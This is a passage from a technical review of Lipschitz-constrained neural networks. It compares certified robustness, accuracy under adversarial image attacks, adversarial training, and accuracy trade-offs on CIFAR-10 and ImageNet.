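On CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget, the strongest attack succeeds on 6.2% to 13.8% of the images that the network otherwise classifies correctly. At the largest budget, it succeeds on 22.8% to 50.2%.

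*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same widening in networks that label every pixel of an image. It suggests that the output changes that the certificate allows for become less feasible as the budget grows, and that the attacks may miss the worst inputs.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is also wider for maximum-norm attacks. A larger BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, compared with 65.8% for a network trained with SABR, a method designed for maximum-norm certificates. To cover this budget, BRONet's certificate has to allow for changes with a 2-norm of up to $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 2/255 \approx 111/255$. Its certified accuracy is only 42.5% at 108/255, so it is at most 42.5% at this larger radius, while the SABR network's certified accuracy is 62.6%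 for the same maximum-norm budget.

A stricter constraint hardly improves the certified results if the training loss already includes the bound. Lai and colleagues compared different convolutional layers in a similar architecture, with the same loss and the same extra images. A network with penalised layers had 86.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, while one with orthogonal layers had 87.2% and 78.3%.

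Exact constraints make the certificates more trustworthy. The usual way to estimate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the bound too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a 2-norm budget of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that budget. Rounding and approximation errors can also make orthogonal layers exceed their limit.

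The best recent results come from much larger networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every training step. They approximate the rotation to save time and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. Their results, again for 2-norm budgets, don't include accuracy under attack:

| Dataset and network | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
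|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with generated training images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

### Attack success at different limits

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested whether tighter limits on a network's Lipschitz constant make attacks fail more often. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the constant capped at a chosen limit, along with an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The attack success rates in the table follow from the two accuracies. The last column can't be compared directly with accuracy under attack, because the attack's 2-norm budget of 0.5 is about 3.5 times the certificate's.

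| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, budget 0.5 | Attack success rate | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | 99.7% | – |
| Limit of 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 63.0% | 0.77% |
| Limit of 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 51.7% | 30.83% |
| Limit of 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 46.0% | 47.20% |
| Limit of 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 33.7% | 62.12% |
| Limit of 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 24.8% | 55.89% |
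| Adversarial, with PGD | 86.99% | 61.88% | 28.9% | – |

Tighter limits steadily lowered the attack success rate. Accuracy under attack peaked at a limit of 4 because the network with a limit of 1 misclassified many images even without an attack. The constrained networks share an architecture that differs from the ordinary network's, so the limit alone may not explain the drop from 99.7% to 63.0%.

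The network with a limit of 128 was much harder to attack than the ordinary one, but its certificate covered almost no images. AutoAttack left 32.76% of the images correctly classified even with the larger budget, so the certificate greatly underestimated this network's robustness.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with similar accuracy on unattacked images. The network with a Lipschitz constraint lost accuracy more slowly as the attack's 2-norm budget grew.

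### Adversarial training without a small bound

Adversarial training gave a better trade-off than any of the limits Chiron and colleagues tested. The adversarially trained network was about as accurate without an attack as the network with a limit of 32, and 20 percentage points more accurate under attack. The only constrained network with a lower attack success rate than the adversarially trained one had a limit of 1, and it was nearly 24 points less accurate without an attack.

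Adversarial training doesn't usually produce small weight norms. In the VGG experiments described earlier, it increased the product of the layers' Frobenius norms relative to the margin. So a network can be robust without a small product bound, although a small bound does guarantee robustness if the margins are large enough. In the norm-penalty experiments, norms fell but attacks worked about as well as before.

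Both results make sense if attackability depends on how quickly the margin can fall near the input. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst points it can find near each training example, but the margin can still change steeply elsewhere, and the product bound covers those regions too.

Limiting the bound may still help on new inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have steeper gradients on new inputs than on their training images. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) combined adversarial training with a penalty on layers with large Lipschitz constants. Networks trained this way were consistently more robust to both 2-norm and maximum-norm attacks than networks trained with adversarial training alone.

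Lipschitz control can also work better than PGD training in small networks. On MNIST, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) found that PGD-trained networks were less robust to large perturbations than Lipschitz-constrained networks with the same architecture, though it predicts that a larger PGD-trained network would do better.

### Does a small constant limit accuracy?

The effect on ordinary accuracy varies widely. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Lipschitz training raised accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on MNIST and lowered it by 2.66 on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the network with a limit of 1 was almost 30 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

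One explanation is that a small constant leaves the network too little capacity. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $\Lambda$. The gap between the scores of the two classes can change by at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda D$ between the two images. The two margins therefore add up to at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda D$, so at least one of them must be small if the images are close together.

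Lai and colleagues make a more general argument using Rademacher complexity. They prove that a network's average ramp loss on the training data is at least its true error rate minus twice the Rademacher complexity of its class of networks, minus a term for chance variation in the training sample. A small Lipschitz constant limits this complexity, so they conclude that networks with a small constant can't reach a low margin loss.

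This theorem is weak evidence for a limit. It allows a loss of zero if the true error rate is zero, so it doesn't show that a small Lipschitz constant causes errors. Its bound on the complexity is also loose. For a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a ramp of width 1, the bound equals the average length of the images, and even a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. Subtracting twice such a number from an error rate gives a negative lower bound on the loss, which is uninformative because the loss can't be negative.

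Their measurements are more persuasive. On CIFAR-100, no training image reached a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for large margins. They therefore designed a loss that gives less weight to images with an already large margin, so the network can improve on others. With one BRONet on ImageNet, this loss raised ordinary accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.4% to 37.6%.

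In principle, a small Lipschitz constant need not cause errors. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if two classes lie at least $2r$ apart, some function with a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$ classifies every input correctly and withstands changes up to $r$. We can construct one by subtracting the distance to the nearest example of class A from the distance to the nearest example of class B and dividing by $2r$. This function is at least 1 on class A and at most $-1$ on class B.

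Real images of different classes are usually much farther apart than the attack budget. In the photographs of aeroplanes and cars that Fawzi and colleagues used, the nearest image of the other class was on average 39% of an image's length away, while a budget of 36/255 is about 0.5% of the length of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image. But the theorem doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from a limited sample, or that a particular architecture can represent it.

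The architecture can limit which functions a network can represent. For example, ordinary stacks of ReLU layers, each with a norm of at most 1, can't represent the absolute value function at full slope. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that two other designs can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One design uses sorting activations under suitable norm limits, and the other is a ReLU network that adds a layer's input to its output. They know of no such proof for networks with several outputs.

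### The ratio and the loss

The value of the constant can't by itself limit accuracy, because dividing all of a network's scores by a number divides the constant by the same number and leaves the answers unchanged. For example, dividing the scores by 128 would let the network that reached 88.55% accuracy with a limit of 128 meet a limit of 1. Only the ratio of the margins to the constant affects the certificate. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* used this freedom by allowing a constant of 1,000 and requiring margins of 100 or 300.

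What made the network with a limit of 1 inaccurate was mainly its training loss. *LipSSD* (2026) credits *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) with showing that a scaling parameter in the loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss at a margin of $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-\tau m})$, where $\tau$ multiplies the scores. Suppose an input is correctly classified with a margin of 0.5:

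- If $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.47, so training still gains a lot by increasing this margin, even at the expense of inputs that the network gets wrong.
- If $\tau = 32$, the loss is about $10^{-7}$, so training concentrates on inputs with small or negative margins.

Raising the limit on the constant from 1 to 32 has the same effect as raising $\tau$ from 1 to 32, so the limits that Chiron and colleagues tested can be read as different loss functions for networks with a constant of at most 1. The predicted probabilities support this explanation. With a limit of 1, the network's confidence was on average 23 percentage points below its accuracy, because its scores couldn't differ enough to give high probabilities. With a limit of 32, confidence and accuracy differed by about 1.5 points.

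Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results also suggest that the training target matters. They trained two networks with 2 billion parameters and a constant of at most 1, but with different settings. The network trained for a budget of 36/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. The one trained for a budget of 1 had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that budget.

Capacity matters when a network has to be both accurate and robust. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes with a budget of 1, Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 layers and increased the width from 1,024 to 4,096. Ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network without adding data eventually lowered certified accuracy while ordinary accuracy kept rising. They added generated images to counter this overfitting.
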